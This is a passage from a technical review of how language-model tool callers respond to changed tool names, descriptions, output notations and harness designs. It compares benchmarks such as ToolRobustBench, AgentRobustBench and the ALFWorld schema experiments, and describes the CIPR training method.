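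In a follow-up experiment, Zheng and colleagues listed explicit aliases beside the changed names for 30 interface tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini's successes rose from 21 to 30. The new names had apparently removed information the model needed, and the aliases restored it. Adding aliases would not distinguish memorization from difficulty in a fine-tuned caller, because a caller that only recognized names would also recover if the alias were the name from its training traces.

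The automatic scorer is also imperfect, so differences of a few points between models deserve little weight. People judged 86 of the records clearly enough to compare with the automatic score, and they disagreed with it about success in 9. The scorer is probably more accurate than this overall, because the sample deliberately includes many hard and failed cases.

### Changes that leave no clear right answer

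The hardest change in ToolRobustBench removes fields from the tool's output, and the models succeeded on only 14.2% of these tasks. Zheng and colleagues therefore checked whether the answer was still recoverable. A person judged 60 of the altered outputs, 20 at each of three strengths, and could recover the answer at least partly in all 20 at the mildest strength, 14 at medium strength and 7 at the greatest. Only one of the 48 tasks at the greatest strength was solved by any of the seven models.

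Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures are not caused by unrecoverable tasks. That is fair for the mild cases, but at the greatest strength the person could recover nothing in 13 of 20 cases, so much of the loss there comes from missing information.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, has a similar problem with some of its tool lists. It applies 22 kinds of change to 199 single-call tasks from five existing benchmarks, including BFCL and RoTBench. It tests OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The paper's listing at the machine-learning conference ICML is titled *When Simulation Lies* and uses the benchmark's earlier name, RobustBench-TC.

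Zhou and colleagues linked each change to a documented failure, usually a bug report about agent software, but some of the links are loose. The report cited for duplicate tool names describes two servers that registered the same name and froze OpenAI's agent software, which is a software fault and not a model's wrong choice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that four of the 22 changes have no exactly matching bug report.

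| Group | What changes | Typical loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Typos in the request; a reworded request, tool description or parameter description | Under 5 |
| Tool list | A second tool with the same name as the right one, or several related tools | 10 to 20 |
| Cost and speed | A near-identical tool whose name or description misleads about price or response time | About 40 |
| Runtime | A timeout, rate limit, rejected login or similar error after the first call | About 30 |

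The effects vary around these averages. Typos alone, for instance, lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, while rewording tool or parameter descriptions never lowered any model's score by more than 5.

Suppose the tool list contains `get_weather` and `get_weather_Budget`, and the description of the second gives a higher price. If a user asks for the cheaper option, the model should call `get_weather`. This is a tricky but fair test of whether the model uses descriptions, and most of the cost and speed changes work roughly this way.

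Under two of the six changes, a model can get no credit for a call that answers the question. In one published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the original list contains `country_info.capital`. The change adds a tool called `cou_info.cap` and makes it the reference answer, but `country_info.capital` stays on the list and the request mentions neither cost nor speed. A model that calls `country_info.capital` is therefore marked wrong. No model scored above 14% on the cost version of this change or above 22% on the speed version.

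Zhou and colleagues call the error a bias towards names, because only the description identifies the abbreviated tool. But the user has expressed no preference, the same flaw as in Tajdini and colleagues' test with cheaper tools. Without these two changes, o4-mini's average loss in the group falls from 33 points to 13. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B's loss falls only from 45 to 36, so small models do have trouble with the other four changes.

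Zhou and colleagues measure each loss against accuracy on all 199 original tasks, but 51 of those tasks come from a benchmark with no tasks in the cost and speed group. Some of that group's 40-point loss may therefore come from the different mix of tasks.

The reference answer for the runtime group is disputable. After the model's first call, the test returns an error message and gives credit only if the model then calls the right tool again. o4-mini succeeded in 62% of cases where the error was a timeout, when retrying makes sense, and in 10% of cases where the message reported invalid or expired credentials. Repeating a call with bad credentials will rarely help, and telling the user may be the better response. Zheng and colleagues treat a refused permission as a failure that usually should not lead to a retry, so the same behaviour could pass one benchmark and fail the other.

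### Different notations for the same call

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested learned different notations for tool calls in training, and the five source benchmarks also require different ones. The parser therefore tries a series of patterns until one yields a call. It accepts Python-style calls, JSON inside several kinds of tag, and lines that begin with "Action" and "Action Input".

Some of the parser's patterns handle the output of particular models. One version of Qwen2.5 trained with ToolRL wrote a colon where Python uses an equals sign, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 sometimes wrote a call like the end of a URL, with a question mark before the parameters. Zhou and colleagues extended the parser over time and re-scored the saved answers. Once the parser finds a call, the scorer checks the name and parameters by the original benchmark's rules, which are mostly strict.

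Under this arrangement, a model can keep its trained notation and still get credit, so notation doesn't explain most losses in the benchmark. Models whose notation the test can't read are still at a disadvantage, because the test records their calls as no call. The scores also overstate how well the models would do with ordinary software, which typically accepts only one notation.

Strict comparison of argument values can mislead just as badly. After Chattopadhyay and colleagues changed the interfaces and let models correct invalid calls, three of the models still had 13 failures in total. In 11 of these, the model chose the right tool and gave acceptable arguments that differed from the reference only in form, such as "regular_season" for "regular season". Strict comparison can also create an apparent gain. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B scored 74.0% with the original interface and 77.7% with the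 changed one, but in 15 of its 23 apparent improvements, the checker had wrongly failed the original answer.

### The same model before and after training

AgentRobustBench includes three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: the instruction-tuned original, one with supervised training on ToolRL's examples, and one with ToolRL's reinforcement learning. This makes it possible to calculate an excess gap. The last four columns of the table give the loss in points.

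| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy on unchanged tasks | Wording | Tool list | Cost and speed | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Supervised training | 59.8 | 1.9 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |

The trained versions lose 45 points on the cost and speed changes, but the untrained model loses just as much. The excess gap is therefore about zero, and the loss is not evidence that training made the model brittle. Tool names also affect all three versions to a similar degree. When the misleading tool had a suffix such as "Budget" or "Fast" instead of a neutral one, accuracy was 14 points lower for the original model, 10 for the supervised version and 16 for the reinforcement-learning version. With only about 100 tasks per change, these three drops are indistinguishable.

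Supervised training made the model much worse at recovering from runtime errors. Its accuracy after an error was between 1% and 3.5% for every type of error, and the excess gap for the group was 34 points. Memorized names can't explain this, because the tools kept their names throughout. Perhaps the training examples contained few failed calls, in which case the cause would be narrow data. An excess gap can therefore be evidence that fine-tuning did harm without showing what the model learned.

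The small excess gaps on the other changes are not evidence against the interface view either, because none of the 22 changes simply renames the right tool and removes its old name. A caller that chose tools purely by name would lose nothing from a reworded description. When the list contains a second tool with the right name, knowing the name doesn't help the caller choose between the two. The test tasks also come from different collections than ToolRL's training examples, so the model had probably never learned to rely on most of these names. The benchmark measures several kinds of difficulty well, but it could hardly detect a caller that had memorized its tools.

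One published failure suggests that a trained caller was reading the tool's description. A user wanted to book a meeting with all the employees who were not travelling, but the only relevant tool listed an organization's members. With the original description, the version trained with reinforcement learning called the tool. With a reworded one, it reasoned that the tool could not filter people by travel and made no call, which was scored as an error. Only the description had changed, so the model must have used it, and declining to call the tool was arguably sensible.

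Zhou and colleagues checked that the rewording preserved meaning by having another language model rate about 50 pairs of each kind from 1 to 5. The averages were between 4.7 and 5.0, and no pair scored below 3. Parameter descriptions scored lowest. In one of them, "standard deviation" became a "variance measure", which could lead a careful reader to supply a different value.

### Longer tool lists and incomplete calls

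Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested three kinds of interface change separately on one general model, Qwen3.5-9B, using 300 multi-speaker dialogues from the DICE-Bench test. They added outdated examples or marketing language to the descriptions, renamed or reordered the parameters, or added one distractor tool. The tools kept their names. Each row of the table comes from a separate run.

| Change | Original accuracy | Changed accuracy | Loss in points |
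|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 76.0 | 74.7 | 1.3 |
| Parameters only | 76.7 | 76.0 | 0.7 |
| Distractor only | 75.7 | 71.0 | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3 | 71.3 | 5.0 |

The distractor accounts for nearly all of the combined loss. The score on the original interface varies by a full point between rows even though the interface is the same, so the losses from the description and parameter changes are within the noise. The design also favours a large loss from the distractor, because every dialogue originally came with a single tool and the model had nothing to choose between until the distractor was added. Adding an eleventh tool to a list of ten might lower the score less.

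The changes seem to have disrupted the writing of a complete call more than the choice of a tool, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the loss to confusion between tools. With all the changes applied, the model failed 22 dialogues that it had solved before. In 20 of them, the call was invalid or incomplete, for example because it lacked a tool name or a required field. The other two calls were valid but contained a wrong value. In a harsher version with three distractors and 200 BFCL requests, all 45 new failures were invalid or incomplete calls. If the distractors had simply attracted the model, many of the failures should have been well-formed calls to the wrong tool.

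That pattern makes the failures easy for software to catch, so a program that checks calls and requests corrections can recover many of them. But it doesn't settle the question of memorization, because a call with an old tool or parameter name is also invalid. To separate memorization from added difficulty, a tester would have to count the invalid calls that contain a name from the training traces. Such calls were probably rare here, because renaming the parameters hurt performance so little.

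Stronger models may be less sensitive to the same changes. GPT-4o-mini fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% on the harsher BFCL version, so it would be a poor control for a small fine-tuned caller.

It is harder to establish how often real interfaces change in these ways. Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined 11 entries, dated between 2022 and 2026, from the public changelogs of Notion, which makes workspace software, and Stripe, a payments company. Six directly matched the edits the researchers had made to documentation and parameters. For example, in one entry, Stripe renamed a parameter that controls settlement timing. Three more resembled distractors, because the company had added or merged neighbouring tools. The last two were larger restructurings that went beyond a meaning-preserving change.

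In this small sample, the most common edits did little harm to Qwen3.5-9B, and the additions that did more harm were less common. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't claim that the 11 entries represent changes in general. The changelogs are also written for programmers, who may update the code behind a tool without changing the definition that the model reads. The audit shows that renamed parameters and growing tool lists do occur, which justifies testing them, but it doesn't measure how often a deployed agent would encounter them.

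### What a decisive test would contain

Tests that introduce typos, damaged results, runtime errors, misleading prices or added tools mainly measure difficulty. They matter for deployment, but a caller that had memorized its tools should not lose more from them than one that reads descriptions. Editing descriptions can reveal whether a model uses them, but a small loss is ambiguous, because a model that understands the new wording and one that ignores it will both do well. A test can detect memorization by replacing a tool's trained name with an equally clear one, provided that the tool comes from the model's own training traces. Neither AgentRobustBench nor the Qwen3.5-9B experiment includes this change, and ToolRobustBench renames tools but tested only general models. PIPE comes closer because it includes untrained controls and counts calls to old names.

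A test could separate memorization from added difficulty by comparing three versions of one model: the original before fine-tuning, a copy trained on traces with fixed tool names, and a copy trained on the same traces with new random names in every example. All three would answer new requests using the tools from the traces, first under their fixed names and then under synonyms. If only the fixed-name copy lost much accuracy under the synonyms and kept writing the old names, memorized names would be the best explanation. If both trained copies lost more than the original without writing old names, something else in the training would be the cause, perhaps the notation or the routine of the task. If all three lost about the same, the synonyms would have made the task harder.

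To separate memorization from added difficulty, people would first have to confirm that each request could be solved from the new interface alone. The scorer would accept equivalent notations and values, and it would separately count unreadable calls, calls to old names, valid calls to the wrong tool and wrong arguments. The tester would also make one change at a time, because a loss from combined changes cannot be divided between them. When Zheng and colleagues combined pairs of changes at medium strength, average success was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% when they applied only the harder change in each pair.

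Such a test would need many more tasks than most of the existing ones have. With 200 tasks and an accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error on one score is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068, or 7 points.

An excess gap combines four scores. If their errors are independent, its margin of error is double that of a single score, or about 14 points, which is nearly as large as the 16-point excess gap in SciWorld. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 1,500 tasks. Comparing the versions task by task on the same tasks would usually require fewer, because the same tasks tend to be hard for every version.

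## What happens when the prompt template or the output format changes

A new name or description changes what a model reads about one tool, whereas a new prompt template or output format can change only the formatting around the names and descriptions, or the notation of the answer. After a template or format change, a caller can fail without making any mistake about its tools.

### One call in three notations

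Here is the Oslo call in JSON, in XML and in TOON, a recent format that drops most of JSON's punctuation to save tokens.

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "date": "2027-03-14"}}
```

```xml
<get_weather><city>Oslo</city><date>2027-03-14</date></get_weather>
```

```text
name: get_weather
arguments:
  city: Oslo
  date: 2027-03-14
```

All three contain the same tool and the same two values. Suppose a caller was trained on JSON traces and a developer moves it to software that expects XML. The caller may choose `get_weather` and fill in both values correctly but still write the call in JSON. The software finds no XML element and either reports an error or passes the JSON to the user as if it were the answer.

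A formatting habit like this can affect the score more than anything else. If a caller picks the right tool and arguments for 90% of requests but writes only half of those calls in a readable notation, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. If it learns to write 95% of them readably, accuracy rises to 85.5%, even though it is no better at choosing tools and arguments.

In practice, a serving program usually parses the tool calls, so it has to know each model's notation. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* had to choose a parser for each model it ran on BFCL. For the Velvet family, it found reports that the training covered tool calling but no description of the notation. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) describes a similar problem with gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly released models,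 which write in a format called Harmony. The chat interface of vLLM, a common serving program, could not yet handle tool calls in that format, so the researchers had to use another interface. A tester who overlooked such a mismatch could easily conclude that the model cannot call tools.

### How much of a score is notation

Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, measured the effect on 300 BFCL items with eight general models from the Qwen3 family. Their strict scorer expects the function's name under the key `name`, so a model that wrote `function_name` got zero even if the function and arguments were right. They then rescored the same answers, treating a few such keys as equivalent.

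Their purpose was to check whether "skills" help. A skill here is a set of instructions that a language model distils from successful traces, and that a developer then adds to the prompt. The rescoring splits the apparent gain from a skill into two parts:

strict gain = (strict gain − rescored gain) + rescored gain

Part of each measured change came from the choice of keys in the output, and the rest remained after rescoring so that the keys no longer mattered. For Qwen3-14B, one skill appeared to lower the score by 11.7 points, but the loss was 1.0 point after rescoring. The skill had made the model more likely to use the key `function_name`. Of the 48 answers that became wrong when the skill was in the prompt, 35 were wrong only because of the key. For Qwen3-8B, rescoring reduced a gain of 11.3 points to 3.7.

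Rescoring does not recover every loss. Qwen3-32B lost 17 points when the prompt spelled out the expected JSON layout, and accepting other keys recovered none of them. An instruction about notation can apparently also cause errors in the content of a call.

Chen, Chen and Kong also tested replacing the skill with a short instruction that only described the required notation. Qwen3-8B rose from 58.0% to 79.3% and Qwen3-14B from 64.3% to 79.3%, both well above their scores with the skill. Llama 3.1 70B gained 65 points from the instruction and 1 point from the skill, so it must have scored 35% or less without the instruction. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor measured 96.5% for the same model on their own selection of BFCL items. Notation probably caused most of the shortfall. On API-Bank, however, which expects calls in square brackets, the BFCL-style JSON instruction lowered accuracy by 19 to 55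 points.

These are all general models that had to learn the notation from the prompt. For narrowly fine-tuned callers, the closest figure comes from Zhang and Zhu, who found that only 21% of Hammer2.1-7B's answers on their test used the required JSON layout. Without the same figure for Hammer's base model, it is unclear how much fine-tuning contributed to this low rate. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page, the fourth version of BFCL now tests format sensitivity as a separate ability, alongside web search and memory.

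### Notations that training puts in

Most of these tests came after *Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that a model fine-tuned on agent traces soon overfits their format and fails to learn the reasoning in them. The traces were in the ReAct style, where each turn has a labelled thought, a labelled action and the action's input, often as JSON. During fine-tuning, the loss on this formatted text quickly fell to about 0.04 per token (a typical probability of e^−0.04 ≈ 0.96), while the loss on ordinary content was still 0.54 (a typical probability of about 0.58).

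The loss curves are weaker evidence than they look. Labels and braces recur in every trace, so any model will quickly learn to predict them, and this doesn't necessarily stop it from learning the rest. The curves also compare tool traces with ordinary conversations, which are harder to predict anyway.

To fix this, Chen, Liu and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the traces as conversations, in which short prompts ask for each part of the action and the model replies. The loss counts only the model's replies, so the model gets little practice in reproducing the fixed layout. They kept 10% of the traces in ReAct form and added 2,000 examples that explicitly ask for ReAct or JSON, so that the model could still produce either on request.

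With Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, the rewriting raised the score on T-Eval, a test of tool use, from 61.8 to 64.9, and on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, from 25.4 to 27.9. Halving only the format-following training data then raised the T-Eval score to 65.9, while halving only the reasoning data lowered it to 63.8. These differences are small, but they suggest that the model needed less format-following data than it was getting.

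Agent-FLAN was meant to avoid overfitting to particular formats, but its experiments never tested the same task in two formats. When Fu and colleagues later retrained it on Llama 3 and reworded the list of actions in ALFWorld, it lost 36 points on average. Moving the labels out of the model's own turns evidently did not make it tolerant of new wording.

Two years later, model developers deliberately train models to use some notations and recommend that customers keep them. OpenAI's coding models edit files with the `apply_patch` tool. According to OpenAI's *Apply Patch* guide, the model writes patch operations, and the customer's application carries them out and reports back. In *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses*, Vaughan (2026) explains that a patch can cover several files, opens and closes with fixed lines, and uses neighbouring lines of code to mark the place to edit. He quotes OpenAI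 as recommending its exact implementation because "the model has been trained to excel at this diff format".

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* advises developers who have built their own coding software to switch to OpenAI's tools, including `apply_patch`, and calls this "a major lever" for performance. OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.1. These are the seller's recommendations, and measuring how much the models depend on the patch format would require testing them on the same edits in several notations. Still, the advice means that a strong general model may also perform best in a particular notation, so a comparison would be unfair if only the small fine-tuned caller had to switch from the notation it was trained on.

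### General models in unfamiliar notations

In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) switched five model configurations from JSON to two compact formats, TOON and TRON. TRON defines a repeated structure once and then refers to it by a short name. If A is defined as a city and a date, TRON can write the Oslo arguments as `A("Oslo","2027-03-14")`. Each prompt explained the format and showed what a valid answer looks like.

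In one condition, the models read tool definitions and results in the new format but still wrote their calls in JSON. The table gives their BFCL accuracy in that condition.

| Model | All JSON | Reads TOON | Reads TRON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 88.8 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93.0 | 90.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 93.3 | 63.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 82.7 | 51.1 | 42.3 |
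| Llama-4-Scout | 85.5 | 81.5 | 76.9 |

None of these models is a narrowly fine-tuned caller, yet several lost 30 points or more with the same tools and requests. The two Qwen3 rows come from one model, which lost 27 fewer points with TOON when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that the reasoning lets it work out the unfamiliar structure first. DeepSeek-R1-Distill also reasons before it answers but still lost heavily, so reasoning doesn't always prevent large losses.

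In the other condition, the models also had to write their calls in the new format. With TOON, Mistral scored 57.1, Qwen3 with reasoning 57.7 and Llama-4-Scout 55.9. Much of the loss came from requests that need several calls at once, such as asking for the weather in both Oslo and Bergen. Accuracy on these requests fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and format. Failing whole categories like this could explain why three quite different models scored so similarly. Mistral scored slightly higher when it read and wrote TOON than when it read TOON and wrote JSON, so part of its difficulty may come from mixing two notations.

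The clearest sign of habit came from a pilot run in which Kutschka and Geiger asked for TOON inside a labelled field of an otherwise plain-text, ReAct-style reply. The models wrote JSON there anyway, and adopted the new format only when the whole reply had to be a single TOON or TRON document. This resembles the legacy calls in trace-trained agents, but here the habit comes from broad training, in which nearly all tool calls are JSON. A fine-tuned caller that writes JSON when the prompt asks for another format may therefore not have learned this from the traces it was fine-tuned on.

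The losses would have looked even worse if the parser had not accounted for the models' output formats. Qwen3 and DeepSeek put their reasoning before the call, and Llama-4-Scout wrapped its answer in code fences. Kutschka and Geiger found that either format could silently reduce the scores for an entire set of runs to zero, so they adjusted the parser before the reported runs.

A new notation sometimes helped. On MCPToolBenchPP, a test with long tool definitions, Mistral scored 8.3 with JSON and 25.3 when it read and wrote TRON. Kutschka and Geiger guess that the shorter definitions gave a small model less clutter to read through, but it is hard to tell whether they are right because the JSON score was so low.

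Changing the notation does less harm when models know the new one well. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares JSON calls with calls written as program code, for 14 models on 309 BFCL items. Eleven models did as well or better with code. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gained 10.6 points each, and the five Anthropic models gained between 0 and 6.5. Requests for several calls at once were again the weak point, with an average loss of 14.1 points, partly because three weaker OpenAI models encoded line breaks wrongly in their scripts. Code is common in training data and TOON is not, which fits the view that these models lose accuracy more because a notation is unfamiliar than because it has changed.

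Some models call tools more accurately when the output format has little notation. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), the model goes through the list of tools and writes YES or NO beside each instead of writing JSON. Tool-calling accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 69.1% for structured calls. The list records whether to use `get_weather` but has no place for the city or the date, so the task is smaller as well as simpler to write. Still, the difference suggests that a wrong choice in JSON need not mean that the model misunderstood the tools.

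The output instruction can even decide whether a model uses its tool. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports how often general models called a tool on graph and molecule tasks under several prompt wordings, each ending with its own clause on the output format. On the graph tasks, the share of episodes in which Qwen2.5-72B called the tool varied by 99 percentage points across wordings. When every wording ended in the same sentence, this variation disappeared. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama it shrank from 69 points to 9, but for Phi-4 it hardly changed, and for Qwen3-8B it grew from 10 to 21. Moving the tool description into the system turn, which changes only the template, shifted each model's highest call rate by 24 to 51 points.

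A general model is a poor baseline for a fine-tuned tool caller unless both use the same prompt template. Otherwise, a performance gap between them may come from the difference in templates.

### Trained callers and merged tools

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested the same models before and after training and changed the structure of the tool call. They turned the text commands of ALFWorld, the household simulation, into tool calls under three schemas. This is how an agent moves to a drawer under each one.

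| Schema | Call | Difference from v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` | None; 13 tools |
| v1.1 | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` | New names for all tools and parameters |
| v2.0 | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` | New names, and 13 tools merged into 5 |

The prompt always lists the current schema's tools, so the change preserves meaning. In v2.0, though, the model has to construct a different kind of call, in which the former tool name is now a parameter value.

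They also varied the *harness*, the software around the model that decides what it sees at each step. The sparse harness describes each tool in one line. The middle one adds a list of the tools that are valid at that moment. The rich one has that list, long descriptions that explain when each tool works, and a line stating what the agent is carrying. The list of valid tools comes straight from the simulator, so it is a strong hint that few real applications could supply.

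Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and GiGPO, always on v1.0. A successful episode earned a reward of 10, and each invalid action carried a penalty of 0.1. GRPO samples eight attempts at a task and gives every step of an attempt the same credit, based on how that attempt compares with the others. GiGPO also compares steps that start from the same situation, so it can credit a good step in a failed attempt. The table gives the percentage of 274 test tasks that the 7-billion-parameter model completed, averaged over three runs. Each agent used the same harness in testing as in training.

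| Training | Harness | v1.0 | v1.1 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sparse | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| | Middle | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Sparse | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| | Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Sparse | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| | Middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

New names alone lowered the trained 7-billion-parameter agents' scores by at most 6 points. The smaller model's score fell from 56.0 to 19.7 on v1.1 with GRPO and the sparse harness, but by only 2 points with GiGPO.

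Merging the tools did far more harm. With GRPO and the sparse harness, the larger model completed 2.7% of tasks on v2.0, compared with 13.5% before training. The trained model scored 52.9 points lower on v2.0 than on v1.0, while the untrained model scored 6.1 points higher, so the merged schema was no harder in itself and the excess gap is 59 points. With the rich harness, the excess gap is 32 points for GRPO and 24 for GiGPO. Training caused these losses, since the untrained model scored high enough under the rich harness to show a drop if the schema were harder.

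The mistakes were mostly about form. With GiGPO on v2.0, 81% of the agent's calls were invalid with the sparse harness and 75% with the middle one. With the rich harness, about 96% of calls were well formed, but roughly a third of those were for actions that were impossible at that moment. Where the schema required `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")`, agents wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")` or `navigate_to("countertop 1")`. One agent wrote `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")` to go to the dining table.

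None of these calls uses the trained name, `Go`, or any name on the list of tools. The agents seem to have kept the pattern of one verb per tool and filled in a suitable word, in one case a value from the new schema. This is a looser interface shortcut than the legacy calls of Gu and colleagues, where agents repeated the exact old name. A tester who counted only calls to old names would miss it.

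Kim and colleagues conclude that training with an informative harness makes agents more robust to schema changes. The results broadly support this, although the middle harness did better than the rich one on both changed schemas with GRPO, and slightly better on v1.1 with GiGPO. It is less clear why the harness helps. Agents were tested with the same harness they were trained with, so the middle and rich versions also reminded them of the valid tools just before each call on v2.0. The reminder cannot be the whole explanation, because the GiGPO agent with the middle harness still wrote invalid calls three times out of four despite having it.

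As a partial check, they trained agents with the sparse harness and switched to a richer one only for the test, keeping the original schema. The GRPO agent went from 55.6 to 55.4 with the rich harness, whereas an agent that had the rich harness throughout reached 77.9. Before training, the same extra information had nearly quadrupled the model's score. Training may already have taught the agent what the descriptions would have told it, or the agent may have stopped using text that was absent in training. For the smaller model, another 100 steps of training with the new harness, a fifth of the original amount, recovered part of the difference. With GiGPO and the rich harness, its score rose from 67.6 to 75.9, compared with 82.1 for training with that harness from the start.

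The pattern recurred in WebShop, where v2.0 split a general `Click` tool into five specialized ones instead of merging tools. The GiGPO-trained 3-billion-parameter agent fell from 54.7% to 33.5% with a sparse harness, and from 65.3% to 61.9% with one that also displayed the options selected so far. With the sparse harness, the agent's turns per task rose from 5.0 to 10.6.

Every agent in the study learned from a single schema, so the results do not show whether training on several harnesses would have restored the lost accuracy. Some developers already train on mixed formats. *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained a family of open models on tool definitions in JSON, XML or Markdown and on calls in JSON, plain XML or XML with types, which gives nine combinations. XML and Markdown each made up 40% of the definitions, and half the calls were in plain XML. Testing whether the variety itself makes a model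 more tolerant of format changes would require a copy trained on the same data in a single format.

Converting between formats can also introduce faults that look like sensitivity to format. Early versions of the K2-Horizon converters dropped or distorted parts of the JSON definitions, such as parameters that accept more than one type. Correcting this raised average accuracy on BFCL's single-turn items from 74.65% to 76.98% across six combinations of formats, because the model now received the complete definitions.

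## Can the dependence be trained away, or must software normalize the interface?

Training on several names or formats, as the developers of Hammer and K2-Horizon did, gives a model more varied practice, but the loss still scores each example separately. A model that finds the weather tool by its description under one set of names and by its position in the list under another gets full credit both times, and nothing in training compares the two choices. Tajdini and colleagues add that comparison in a method called Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR). Other researchers leave the model's parameters unchanged and use software to rename the tools before the model reads them or to repair faulty calls afterwards. CIPR also needs some of this software.

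### One task under two interfaces

CIPR prepares each training example in four steps.

1. Software replaces every name with a neutral one, so `get_weather(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. Descriptions, types and values stay the same. These are *canonical names*.
2. Every tool gains a degraded twin, a copy that is a worse choice. Its description may state that it is deprecated or slower, or its schema may have an unrelated parameter where the task needs a different one.
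3. All the tools, including the twins, get new neutral names.
4. Software shuffles the order of the tools and of the parameters within each tool.

The first step produces the canonical interface, and the other three perturb it. For a list with a forecast tool and a news tool, the two versions could look like this.

| Tool | Canonical interface | Perturbed interface |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | `function_01`, first | `function_42`, third |
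| News | `function_02`, second | `function_15`, first |
| Forecast, marked deprecated | Absent | `function_73`, fourth |
| News, marked slower | Absent | `function_88`, second |

The software that builds the pair gives the same tool both names, `function_01` and `function_42`, so the method needs no extra labels to match them. When the model is in use, an adapter renames the incoming tools as in the first step and translates the model's call back, so the weather service still receives `get_weather`. Function masking, by contrast, hides names only during training.

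### Comparing choices of tool

The correct call contains `function_01` under one interface and `function_42` under the other, so comparing the model's token probabilities directly would penalize it for being right. CIPR converts them into probabilities of choosing each tool. Whenever the model is about to start a call or a final answer,

P(tool a) = P(open) × P(name of a | open) / Σ_b P(name of b | open)

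P(no call) = 1 − P(open)

where "open" stands for the tokens that begin a call and b runs over the listed tools. Suppose the model opens a call with probability 0.95 and then divides its probability between the two names 0.947 to 0.053. The result is 0.90 for the forecast tool, 0.05 for the news tool and 0.05 for no call.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such distribution p is from a reference q:

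D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

It is zero when p and q are equal. In CIPR, q is the model's own distribution under the canonical interface. Training holds q fixed, so p moves towards q.

CIPR uses the divergence in two ways. The *rescoring* term takes one response to the canonical prompt, replaces the tool names in the prompt and the response with new ones, and averages the divergence over the decisions in that response. It needs no new text from the model. It also leaves out the twins, because reasoning that suits a list of two tools may not suit a list of four. The *rollout* term includes the twins. The model writes several responses under each interface (four in most runs), and the term compares the average distribution of the two groups. The full objective is

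L = L_task + λ₁ × (rescoring term) + λ₂ × (rollout term)

In the function-calling experiments, L_task is ToolRL's reinforcement-learning loss, λ₁ is 0.02 and λ₂ is 0.005.

To see what the rollout term does, take the forecast and news tools and add only the deprecated forecast twin. The reference is 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, as above. Under the perturbed interface, the model gives 0.70 to the forecast tool, 0.20 to the twin, 0.05 to the news tool and 0.05 to no call. The twin does not exist in the canonical interface, so its reference probability is zero and the logarithm would be infinite. CIPR substitutes a tiny constant, 10⁻¹²:

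D = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.90) + 0.20 ln(0.20/10⁻¹²) = −0.176 + 5.204 ≈ 5.03

The other two tools contribute nothing, because their probabilities match. If training lowers the twin to 0.02 and returns the difference to the forecast tool, D falls to 0.45. If the 0.20 had gone to the news tool instead, D would have been only 0.23, even though the news tool is a worse choice for a weather question. The rollout term therefore mostly penalizes twins, and the choice of constant largely determines its size.

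ToolRL's reward already counts a call to a twin as wrong. Tajdini and colleagues tried a heavier penalty for such calls, without the consistency terms, and accuracy on one group of changes barely moved (51.4%, compared with 51.7%). Adding the consistency terms raised it by about 2 points. One reason may be that the reward depends only on the tool the model called, whereas the divergence also depends on the probability of a twin that the model nearly called.

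### Results on changes absent from training

Tajdini and colleagues tested CIPR on 2,501 BFCL items under 13 kinds of change, none of which they used in training. The changes fall into three groups: typos and distractors, a cheaper or faster equivalent when the request asks for one, and the same equivalent when the request states no preference. In the table, "changed" is the average accuracy over the three groups. The models labelled "several interfaces" trained on the same perturbed interfaces as CIPR but without its consistency terms, much like ToolRL-DR, an earlier recipe from Zhou and colleagues.

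| Model | Names at test time | Original | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B**, before training | Original | 63.7 | 33.9 | 29.8 |
| | Canonical | 61.5 | 43.2 | 18.3 |
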